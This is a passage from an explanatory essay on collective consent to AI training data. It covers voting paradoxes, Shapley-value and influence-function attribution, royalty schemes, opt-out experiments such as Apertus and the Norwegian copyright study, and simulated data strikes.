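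Bachmann and colleagues do leave room for her. They want people to decide collectively which kinds of data a system may use as well as deciding individually whether to provide their own. She could therefore refuse first and vote afterwards. (Whether others should respect a refusal that makes no difference to the model is a moral question, which no voting rule settles.)

A community's vote on what a training set should contain can conflict with individuals' decisions to withhold their data. Suppose a community votes that records of a rare disease should make up 1,000 of the 10,000 records in a training set, and 600 of the 1,000 patients with the disease then refuse. The developer can either accept a share of about 4% instead of 10%, or keep to the vote by counting each remaining record two and a half times. Repeating a record makes a model more likely to memorise it, so the patients who agreed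 might face a greater privacy risk because others refused.

### Strategic votes and missing voters

Any of these votes can give people a reason to misstate what they want. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every rule that accepts all preferences and picks one winner from three or more possible winners either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences.

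In the town's package vote, if the doctor withheld her approval from both pairs that include her own data, the pair she likes best would win outright. She would then score 6 instead of an average of 3.33 from the lottery. If all three holders did this, the single datasets would have the most approvals, and a lottery among them would give each holder an average of only 1.67.

Averages are easy to manipulate as well. If three people want medical text to make up 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, the average is 20%. The third person can raise it to her preferred 30% by asking for 60%. The median stays at 20% however much more she asks for. Median rules remove the incentive to lie when people are choosing a single number and each person has one ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest medians for a different purpose, setting the standards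 that a finished system must meet. Medians work less well for a whole mix. If each of the three holders in the town asks for a mix split equally between the other two datasets, the median for every dataset is 50%, and the shares add up to 150%. Scaling them back to 100% can make exaggeration worthwhile again.

The organisers can influence the result without voting, by choosing how to group the data into types. When the town's approval ballot lists clinic, pharmacy and travel data separately, clinic and pharmacy data together get two thirds of the mix. If the organisers instead combine clinic and pharmacy data into one type called "health", and health and travel get equal approval, health data gets half.

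A strategic voter needs to know a good deal about how others will vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so manipulation may be rarer than the theorem suggests. Low turnout is probably the more common problem. Suppose 60 of 1,000 contributors respond to a question about their data, 31 in favour of its use and 29 against. The developer can use 971 people's data under an opt-out rule and 31 people's under an opt-in rule. A majority vote lets it use everyone's, but would have excluded everyone's if two of the 31 had voted against.

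Paradoxes arise more easily when some people skip questions. Brams and colleagues show that if everyone answers every question, the full paradox needs at least three questions, but with abstentions two are enough. In their example with 15 voters, eight answer only one of the two questions. Both items pass by 6 to 5, though nobody voted for both. Under some rules, a person can get a worse result by voting than by not voting, and Bachmann and colleagues want developers to test for this. One response to low turnout is to ask a smaller group chosen by lot to study the question and decide, as citizens' assemblies on consent to data use have done.

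### Who gets a vote

The doctor, the pharmacist and the bus operator hold the datasets, but the combined data would identify the town's residents. Most residents have no dataset to withhold and no vote under any of the four rules. People elsewhere who might use the model have no vote either.

Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public if necessary. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the expertise to take part. They do not specify who the stakeholders are in any particular case, and they accept that some people may deserve more weight than others.

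The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that supports giving voters unequal weights. In a choice between two options, weighting each person's vote in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose maximises total welfare. Suppose that using a set of records would benefit each of 100 people with a rare disease by 8 units of welfare and harm each of 1,000 other people by 0.5. An ordinary majority vote would reject the use by 1,000 to 100, whereas a vote weighted by stakes would approve it by 800 to 500. But someone has to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own.

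Someone also has to decide who votes on the weights. Bachmann and colleagues say that people should settle such questions democratically too, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That still leaves the question of who chooses the council. They exclude the developer from the stakeholders in their model of a finished AI system because the developer ultimately decides how the system works. For the same reason, a vote on training data controls the training set only if something obliges the developer to follow the result.

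## Measuring one person's share in a model

Weighting people's votes by their stakes, or paying them for their data, requires measuring how much each person's data matters to the model. A contributor considering refusal would also want to know what effect it would have. Machine learning researchers have several methods for estimating this, which can give very different numbers for the same person.

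### Retraining without one contribution

The most direct measure is the leave-one-out effect. If $N$ is the set of all contributors and $v(S)$ is again the score of a model trained on the data of group $S$, the effect for contributor $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

In the boiler example, where A and B supplied the same manual and C a glossary, the leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 6.

These numbers are right for working out what happens if one person alone opts out, but they are a poor guide to payment. They add up to 6, although the model scores 12, and A and B would get nothing for a manual that the model needs. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* and add that when there are many data sources, the effect of each may be close to zero.

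### Averaging over every order of arrival

The data Shapley value avoids this problem. Suppose the contributors arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the points her data adds when she arrives. Her value is her average credit over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
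| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

The usual formula gives the same average by going through groups instead of orders. With $n$ contributors,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The square bracket is what $i$ adds to group $S$, and the weights make every group size count equally.

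The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953. It is the only way of dividing up the score that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Null player.** Someone whose data adds nothing to any group gets zero. (A is not a null player, because her manual adds 6 points if she arrives first.)
- **Symmetry.** Two people whose data adds the same amount to every group get the same value, as A and B do.
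- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the score of the full model, here 12.
- **Linearity.** If the score is the sum of two other scores, each person's value is the sum of her values for those two.

Because Shapley values are linear, a single ability can be valued separately. On the three questions that need both a manual and the glossary, the values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C, and on the other nine they are 3 each. C therefore gets two thirds of the credit for an ability that her glossary alone would not give the model. These shares don't show who could prevent the ability. C could remove it by refusing, while A's refusal would have no effect as long as B's copy remained.

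If B opts out, the model still scores 12, but only two orders are left. If A comes first, A adds 6 and C adds 6. If C comes first, C adds 3 and A adds 9. A's value rises from 3.5 to 7.5, by B's whole share plus half a point of C's, and C's falls from 5 to 4.5, although neither of them has changed anything. C's value falls because her glossary adds more when a manual is already there, which happens less often with only one manual left.

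A person's Shapley value therefore depends on everyone else's data as well as their own. One person's choice about their data changes everyone else's share, even when the choice doesn't affect the model.

The values are also a poor guide to what a group could achieve by refusing together. A and B have the smallest combined value of any pair, 7, but the model loses 9 points if both refuse. A and C have a combined value of 8.5, but the model loses only 6 points if both refuse. Campaigners who recruited the people with the highest values would therefore pick the wrong pair. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies deletion requests jointly and examines the worst case for the developer, in which the group that withdraws is the one whose withdrawal changes the model most.

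Computing exact values is infeasible for most real training sets because each extra contributor doubles the number of groups. With 20 contributors, there are more than a million models to train. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, cite a proof that the exact calculation is #P-hard in general, so a fast general method is very unlikely. Researchers usually sample some of the orders at random. Yang and colleagues reduce the work further by considering, for each test question, only the training data that can affect the answer. This is exact for some simple models that answer from the few most similar examples, but in a large neural network, the data that can affect an answer may not be a small set.

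### Estimating a removal without retraining

Retraining a large model even once takes a lot of computation. An influence function instead uses calculus to estimate, from the trained model alone, the effect of removing data from the training set. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard derivation below.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss (the model's error on the training examples) as small as possible. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and give the examples in some group $S$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

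$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} \ell(z_i, \theta) \right\}$$

Each example already has a weight of $1/n$, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ deletes the group. Finding the new minimum would mean retraining. The influence function instead takes the direction in which the parameters start to move when $\varepsilon$ is very small and extends it in a straight line. At a minimum the slopes of the loss add up to zero, and differentiating that condition gives

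$$\theta_{\text{without } S} - \theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, the direction in which that example pulls the parameters, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves. A second straight-line step turns the change in the parameters into a change in whatever the user cares about, such as the error $f$ on a test:

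$$\text{change in } f \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} g_i$$

The estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo and colleagues stress that this comes from the two straight-line steps and is not a property of real retraining.

A model with one parameter can show how the sum goes wrong. Suppose the parameter is an estimate of the right water pressure for a boiler, and training sets it to the average of what ten posts recommend. Eight posts recommend 1 bar, and two copies of a mistaken post recommend 2 bar, so the estimate is 1.2 bar. If the correct pressure is 1 bar, the squared error is 0.04.

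The influence function predicts that removing either mistaken post will lower the squared error by 0.032. Adding the two predictions gives a drop of 0.064, which is impossible because the error starts at 0.04 and can't be negative. Removing both posts lowers it by 0.04, to zero.

### Groups whose members resemble each other

Heo and colleagues correct the sum by letting the test error curve. Writing $u_S = H^{-1}\sum_{i \in S} g_i$ and $H_f$ for the curvature of $f$, their estimate is

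$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla f^{\top} u_S \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S$$

The second term adds up a number for every pair of examples in the group. For most pairs, this number is positive if the two examples shift the model in similar ways and negative if they shift it in opposing ways. In the pressure example, the term is 0.0256, which reduces the predicted drop in error from 0.064 to 0.0384, close to the true 0.04. If the two copies had been helpful, removing them would have raised the error, and the term would have made the predicted rise larger. The plain sum therefore tends to understate how much people with similar, useful data can raise the error by refusing together.

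To test the estimate, Heo and colleagues removed groups of examples chosen to be similar from six combinations of dataset and model, retrained each model from scratch and compared the real changes in test error with the predicted ones. The models were small, ranging from logistic regression to an image classifier called ResNet-9. The plain sum ranked the groups well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but on the harder combinations its rankings barely correlated with the real ones. The corrected estimate did better in all six cases and raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

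They also used it to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Each method picked 5% of about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) aimed at each of seven tasks. The average score was 63.0 with randomly chosen examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the best individual influence scores, and 66.9 when the pairwise term was included. On school mathematics problems, picking by individual score lowered the result from 46.8 to 19.4. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other, so the model learns the same thing from them many times over. The experiment tested choosing data, not withdrawing it, but it shows that the sum of individual scores can be a very poor estimate of a group's influence in a modern language model.

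A sum can also hide disagreement within a group. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that a group's estimated influence may be near zero because no member matters much, or because large helpful and harmful effects cancel out. Their method splits the group into clusters and weights each one separately. In one group of handwritten digits, the two clusters pushed the model's error in opposite directions for several of the ten digits. Reweighting raised the share of variation that the estimate explained ($R^2$) from 0.89 to 0.95 for a logistic regression model, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9. These figures don't show how well the method predicts real retraining, because Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with a mathematical stand-in for retraining that penalises large changes in the model's outputs.

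The plain sum did much better here than in the work of Heo and colleagues. This may be partly because the two studies used different measures, but Choi and colleagues also picked their groups at random. Novelists or news publishers who refuse together have supplied similar material, so they are probably more like the groups for which the sum fails. Even the corrected formula extrapolates from the model trained on all the data, so it could easily miss a sudden drop like the 9 points lost when A and B both leave.

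Another approach is to learn the effects of groups of data from examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 different subsets of data and trained a second model to predict which subsets would help with which test questions. On datasets it had not seen, its predictions scored an average of 26 for agreement with the real results, where 100 is perfect agreement. The best gradient-based method scored 18. Both scores are low for a method that would be used to decide who gets paid.

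### Keeping accounts during a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to calculate Shapley values while training just one model instead of many. The method, In-Run Data Shapley, splits the calculation across the thousands of small updates that make up a training run.

At each update, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient $g_z$ for each example $z$, and moves the parameters against the sum of the gradients by a small amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Wang and colleagues ask how much the loss on a chosen test text would have fallen if the program had used only some of the batch. This gives every subset of the batch a score, so each example has a Shapley value for that update.

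They don't have to try out the subsets. Each update is small, so a Taylor expansion (an approximation by a straight line, or by a curve with one bend) describes the change in loss quite accurately. On GPT-2 the straight-line version was generally within 10% of the true change. Along a straight line the examples' effects simply add up, so the value of $z$ is its own term:

$$\eta \; g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_z$$

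The value is positive if the training example and the test text pull the parameters in the same direction. The more accurate version subtracts

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g_z^{\top} H_{\text{test}} \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} g_j$$

which lowers the value of an example when similar ones are in the same batch. By linearity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over all the updates. The simple version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and the more accurate one about twice as long.

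In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using the Pile, a collection of texts. Around 16% of the training texts had negative values, meaning they made the model worse at predicting the test texts. When the team removed these texts and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss with about 25% fewer updates. By this measure, quite a few contributors would have improved the model by opting out.

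The team also tested whether a text can contribute to output that looks nothing like it. They took a Wikipedia passage about a musician recruiting a new band and had GPT-4 write a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. Among about 320,000 training texts, the passage ranked about 142nd on average for its contribution to the story, while a measure based on shared words ranked it near 21,000th. Wang and colleagues conclude that writers may deserve royalties for output that copies none of their words. The result also means that stopping a model from repeating a text does not remove the text's contribution. But the high rank doesn't mean the passage was necessary, since the model had many other texts about musicians.

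These values also depend on the order of training. If the program trains on A's manual before B's, it will presumably have less to learn from B's copy, and A will get more of the credit. Each update also starts from parameters that everybody's data has already shaped. An in-run value describes one particular run and doesn't measure how the model would have differed without the person.

Wang and colleagues derived their formula for the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most developers use Adam, which rescales each update according to earlier ones. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated Shapley values by retraining under both methods and found almost no correlation (0.06) between the two sets. The paper concludes that a data point has no value independent of the training method. I suspect part of the gap is noise, because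 values estimated by retraining vary a good deal between runs.

Within a single Adam training run, scores from the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.84 with the effects of real updates. Ding and colleagues adapted the formula to Adam, which raised the correlation to 0.99, and training still ran at 95% of its normal speed. However, the largest model they used had only 124 million parameters.

Work on bigger models has mostly dealt with fine-tuning or with very large blocks of data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) fine-tunes the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, a scale it describes as matching the largest in work on efficient data Shapley computation. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) applies in-run values to pretraining, but it treats each language as a single contributor. Calculating exact values for even ten languages would require pretraining 1,023 separate models.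 None of this work gives a value for one person's posts in the pretraining of a large model.

### Dividing up royalties

Shapley values could still work for a few large rights holders, and Wang, Deng and colleagues designed their royalty scheme for that case. When a user pays for a picture or text $x$, the score of a group of owners is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on their data would produce $x$:

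$$v(S; x) = \log p_S(x)$$

Each owner's royalty share is her Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values counted as zero.

The team tested the scheme by fine-tuning a model, already trained on other paintings, on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The artist whose style a picture most resembled received the largest share. With text, medical abstracts received the most credit for a new medical abstract, and proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

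The results are odder when none of the owners has much to do with the output. Wang, Deng and colleagues asked for a Coca-Cola logo from a model whose paid contributors were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and the four shares came out nearly equal. They consider this sensible because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But the formula always divides all the royalties among the owners, so each of the four would receive about a quarter of the royalties for a logo that none of them had supplied.

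The scheme must also settle how much the developer keeps. One suggestion is to treat the developer as another contributor and count every score as zero without them. In the boiler example, this gives the developer 6.75 of the 12 points, C 2.75, and A and B 1.25 each. The developer's share is the average score over groups of every size, from no data contributors to all of them. If a model does nearly as well on a small part of the data as on all of it, the developer would keep almost all the points.

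### Choosing the score and copying the data

The axioms determine how to divide a score, but somebody has to choose the score first. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that reasonable choices can lead to very different values even when they don't change the finished model. One such choice is how to handle groups of data points too small to train a proper model. A widely available software package for data valuation ignores groups of fewer than five by default.

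Suppose the developer in the boiler example decides that one document is never enough and gives each contributor alone a score of zero. The full model is the same and still scores 12, but C's value rises from 5 to 6, while A's and B's fall from 3.5 to 3. Diehl and Wilson also describe methods that need little computation to search through defensible scores for one that favours chosen contributors. The developer would normally do the valuing because it has the data and the model, but it also pays the contributors.

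The treatment of small groups matters a great deal when there are many contributors. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that, under certain conditions, the value of one owner among $I$ is close to

$$\frac{n_i\, c_i}{\bar n} \cdot \frac{1}{I}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the size of her dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size and $c_i$ measures how far her data differs from other people's in a way that affects the score. Each fraction in the bracket comes from one group size. With a million owners the bracket is about 14.4, and groups of fewer than a thousand people account for 7.5 of that. Roughly half of a person's value would then come from hypothetical models that nobody would ever build. (The proof assumes that the score changes smoothly with the make-up of the data, so it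 does not cover an ability that appears suddenly.)

An honest developer can at least check how much the choice of score matters. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025) offer a measure of how much the values for a given dataset would change if the score changed.

Chance affects the values too. Training uses random starting points and random batches, so two runs on the same data give different models, and one person's effect can be smaller than that difference. In-run values avoid this problem only because they describe a single run. The royalty proposal avoids it by dealing with large collections, and acknowledges that payments for very small sources would be tiny and possibly noisy.

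Contributors can also manipulate the values by copying their data. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each get half of the payment. If one submits her data twice, she gets two thirds. In the boiler example, a second copy from A would raise her total from 3.5 to 4.5 and cut B's value to 2.25. But submitting the glossary twice would lower C's total from 5 to 4.5, because one of the copies would more often arrive before any manual, when a glossary adds only 3 points.

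*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. As one party added copies of its data, its total value rose and the honest party's fell. Removing duplicates before the valuation would catch exact copies but not paraphrases. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) gives less weight to some groups so that a party gains nothing by copying its data. This variant keeps symmetry, linearity and the null-player condition but not efficiency, so part of the score may go to nobody.

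### Paying people who may withdraw

Opt-outs complicate any payment scheme based on these values. If B withdraws after the developer has paid everyone, C has been overpaid by half a point and A underpaid by four points. In *DeRDaVa*, Tian, Sim and colleagues (2023) consider it impractical to recalculate the values after every deletion, partly because contributors might have to give money back. They propose estimating in advance how likely each person is to stay, for instance from surveys or past behaviour, and paying more to those who probably will.

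Suppose that A and C are certain to stay and B has an even chance of leaving. Averaging over the two possibilities gives A 5.5, B 1.75 and C 4.75. A and B supplied the same manual, but B gets less than a third of what A gets because she might use her right to withdraw. This makes sense for a developer that wants a reliable model. But B would get less money for keeping the right to refuse, and people who need the money would find it hardest to give up.

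It is even harder to account for someone who never agreed to take part. Wang, Deng and colleagues leave open what to do about owners who are unable or unwilling to negotiate. A developer could calculate the value of such a person's data and pay her for it, but the calculation would not reflect her objection. For example, if C dislikes models that can repair boilers, her value of 5 still measures how much her data helped to build one.

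## Experiments in which groups withhold or change their data

To find out what a large number of refusals would do to a model, researchers can remove the whole group's data, such as the data from all the websites that block AI crawlers, then retrain the model and compare the results. The difference is the group's leave-one-out effect, and measuring it doesn't require estimating anyone's individual share.

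### Training without the sites that block crawlers

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied websites' opt-outs to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but if a site began blocking crawlers in 2024, its older pages may still be in the archive. The team therefore looked up the robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 and removed every page from sites that blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers. The resulting "compliant" collection had 8% fewer tokens. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health, though the overall mix of topics hardly changed.

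Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the opted-out data. To measure it, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and gave them ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. For one model, they also removed data from 1,158 news publishers, which made up about another 4% of the tokens.

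| Test | All pages | Compliant | Compliant, no news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| WinoGrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

The compliant model did slightly better, but its lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers on which guessing scores 50. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything was ahead by 0.3 points. (The paper prints an average of 42.6 for the model without news publishers, but its ten scores average 42.75.) The results support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the gap in general knowledge was close to zero, but they don't show that respecting opt-outs improves a model.

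All three models were trained on the same amount of text. The compliant model's training data included other pages in place of the blocked ones, so the experiment measures how well the rest of the web can substitute for them. A developer that had already used every page it could find would have no replacements.

The gap was larger for some kinds of knowledge. On Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions, the compliant model did noticeably worse with facts from tables and lists, and with false statements written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues think that blocked scientific and medical sites contain many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods. Opt-outs may well shift the balance between reliable and unreliable sources. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one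 AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. (The site's owner makes this choice, and the journalists may have no say.)

The clearest loss was in medicine. The team trained a compliant model on 1.6 trillion tokens, then continued for another 100 billion with or without the blocked pages on one subject. On PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, the model scored 61.4 without the blocked medical pages and 63.0 with them. On Pinocchio's questions about public health and science, it scored 44.5 without them and 46.9 with them. Putting back blocked news or mathematics and science pages made no consistent difference.

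These medical gains are modest, and the PubMedQA gain did not appear in a shorter version of the experiment with 100 billion tokens in total. The amount of text could also be part of the explanation, since the blocked medical sites supplied around 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites.

### Why copies weaken an opt-out

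Fan and colleagues measured the percentage of documents that shared 50 consecutive words or tokens with pages from the *New York Times*, which blocks crawlers. It was 0.354% in the full collection and 0.267% in the compliant one, so about three quarters of the matches remained.

Many of these came from other sites that had republished the newspaper's articles. For example, one personal website had copied a report about a quantum computing laboratory set up by Google and NASA. The *Times* is in much the same position as A when B has posted the same boiler manual.

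Some matches are with text that the blocked site republished or quoted from other sources. Medical Xpress, a news site that blocks crawlers, often republishes university press releases and agency reports that are freely available elsewhere. Some matches with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, came from quotations, including lines from Poe's "The Raven".

A model can also learn facts without the original text, because other people report them too. Even the model trained without the 1,158 news publishers did no worse on Pinocchio's questions about political claims and about facts that change over time. A newspaper that opts out to keep models from learning the news would need a great many other people to stop writing about it.

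Opting out slightly reduced copying. The team gave each model the first 256 tokens of *Times* articles and compared what it wrote next with the real text. The average score for the longest exact match fell from 23.11 to 21.27, and it also fell with shorter and longer openings. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the articles, the score fell from 28.9% to 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions that could easily be chance.

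### What small models and fixed tests can miss

Those questions about the *Times* each have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The small models had learned so little from the articles that removing the articles could hardly lower the score. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, answered 89.8% correctly without being shown the articles. The experiment does not show how much lower a large model would score if its developer respected the opt-outs.

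Some of the general tests have the same weakness. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the model trained on everything scored 20.8% and the compliant one 20.2%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Both scored 32.0% on MMLU, a four-option test of school and university subjects. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that small models give noisy results and that larger ones memorise more readily. Their models were also too small to test scientific reasoning properly. They leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

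A fixed set of questions can hide a loss at any scale. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual recall, drops the questions whose reference pages belong to publishers that have opted out of AI training. This cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855. Many of the original questions were about obscure facts that might appear on only a few websites, and a model would be most likely to lose such facts through opt-outs. A model whose developer respected opt-outs could therefore score well on the reduced test despite having lost these facts.

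### Larger models and larger refusals

The National Library of Norway and two universities ran a bigger experiment after Norwegian publishers and other rights holders asked for compensation. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how they trained seven-billion-parameter models with and without books and newspapers controlled by publishers. These sources made up about 26 billion of the full collection's 82 billion words, a far larger share than the 8% withheld in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

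When the team trained models from scratch, the one with the publishers' texts scored 6.7% higher on average than the one without them. This comparison doesn't isolate the quality of those texts, because the collection without them was about half the size. The team trained both models for the same number of steps, so it repeated the smaller collection more often.

The difference almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or its undisclosed training data already contained something similar to the publishers' material. In either case, a developer could build a new model on an older one, and contributors who refuse now would have little effect on it.

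Adding only fiction lowered the average score by 1.4%, although the model's writing became more varied. The tests covered skills such as translation, summarising and answering questions, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot comprehension. The result therefore doesn't show whether a novelist's refusal would affect a model's ability to write novels.

The project also faced an actual withdrawal of data. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded that the agreements covering their texts be reinterpreted, and the team could not release its models as planned. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text, roughly one in every forty words in the smaller collection, and trained replacement models that performed as well as the originals.

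Books had a clearer effect in *Stacked from One* (2026), which describes a way to help models handle longer texts. Continuing to train without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books taken offline after infringement allegations, left the models worse at predicting text. This is a side result, but prediction error may reveal losses that question-and-answer tests miss.

### Apertus

Apertus is a family of language models from a group of Swiss institutions, and its developers include several researchers who worked with Fan. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages. They show that a developer can apply opt-outs retroactively at a much larger scale than in the experiment with 1.5 billion parameters.

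The team listed the million English-language websites and the million websites in other languages that supplied the most text, and looked up their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted all its pages from the collection, which covered 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. If the team couldn't get a site's file, it kept the pages. It presumably also kept pages from sites outside both lists, such as small blogs, even if those sites had since started blocking crawlers.

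The larger model's results before post-training were mixed:

| Model | General language tests, average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 |

Apertus roughly matched Llama on general language tests but scored more than ten points lower on MMLU. On XCOPA, a multilingual reasoning test, it scored highest of the models compared. These scores don't measure the data compliance gap, because the models also differ in their languages, training methods and other data. For example, about 40% of Apertus's pretraining data is not in English, which could help on XCOPA and hurt on MMLU. Measuring the gap at this size would require training a second 70-billion-parameter model in the same way, but with the blocked pages included.

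Apertus also copies very little of its training text, but opt-outs are probably not the main reason. Its developers used a "Goldfish" training objective, which skips some tokens when calculating the model's error so that the model does not learn whole passages word for word. To test this, they put passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data up to 128 times. On average, the models reproduced them no more closely than passages they had never seen.

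Here too, copies let the models reproduce 22 of the 10,672 test passages almost exactly. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible, which appear on the web in many versions with slightly different line breaks. The choice of which tokens to skip depends on the 50 tokens before them, so the models could learn a word from one version even if it was skipped in another.

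### Data strikes

In a data strike, users withhold their data together to put pressure on a company, whereas individual opt-outs can add up without anyone organising them. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes using film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the recommender and counted how many of the films that users had rated highly still appeared near the top of its rankings.

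The strikers kept using the service, but as guests without a history, so they got the same recommendations as any other guest. The researchers compared the loss with the whole benefit of personalised recommendations over these general ones.

| | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost when 30% strike, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

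The larger dataset protected non-strikers because it contained more people with similar tastes. Their loss also grew faster than the number of strikers. With 20 million ratings, a strike had to include about 77% of users to harm non-strikers as much as a 30% strike did with one million. That loss was six times what a 30% strike caused in the larger dataset, with about two and a half times as many strikers.

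Most of the overall loss in the larger dataset therefore fell on the strikers, who gave up their own personalised recommendations. A recommender works well for a person only if it has her ratings, but a chatbot can explain how to repair a boiler to someone who has never contributed any data. A strike against a general language model would thus have to rely mostly on the weaker effect, the one on everyone else.

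A 30% strike on the smaller dataset lowered the share of well-liked films that the recommender found from 77.4% to 76.7%. A boycott of the same size, in which people stopped using the service altogether, lowered it to 53.9%, because the company lost those users' business as well as their data. Vincent and colleagues argue that even small losses in accuracy can be expensive for a company such as Netflix. They consider 30% realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of people had at some point joined a boycott or chosen products for political reasons. But those people were not all acting against the same company at the same time.

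A strike by similar people can affect others like them more than it affects everyone else. When half of the women in the smaller dataset withheld their ratings, the recommender found 0.38% fewer good films for the other women and 0.09% fewer for everyone else. When half of the horror fans did the same, the figures were 0.24% and 0.03%. This fits the evidence from influence functions that similar contributors have a larger combined effect than their separate effects suggest. But when half of the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly.

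These simulations assume that the company deletes the strikers' past data and retrains. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that the effect of a strike depends on whether regulation can force companies to do so. Without such regulation, a strike affects only new data, like an ordinary opt-out. Users are also tempted to let others strike, because a user who doesn't join keeps her own recommendations and still benefits if the strike wins concessions. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes this general problem in collective action.

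Users can also contribute their data to a competitor of the company they object to, as Vincent and Hecht (2021) propose in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*. This might help them in collective bargaining, but it improves the competitor's model, so it wouldn't help someone who doesn't want any model to have a particular ability.

### Changing data together

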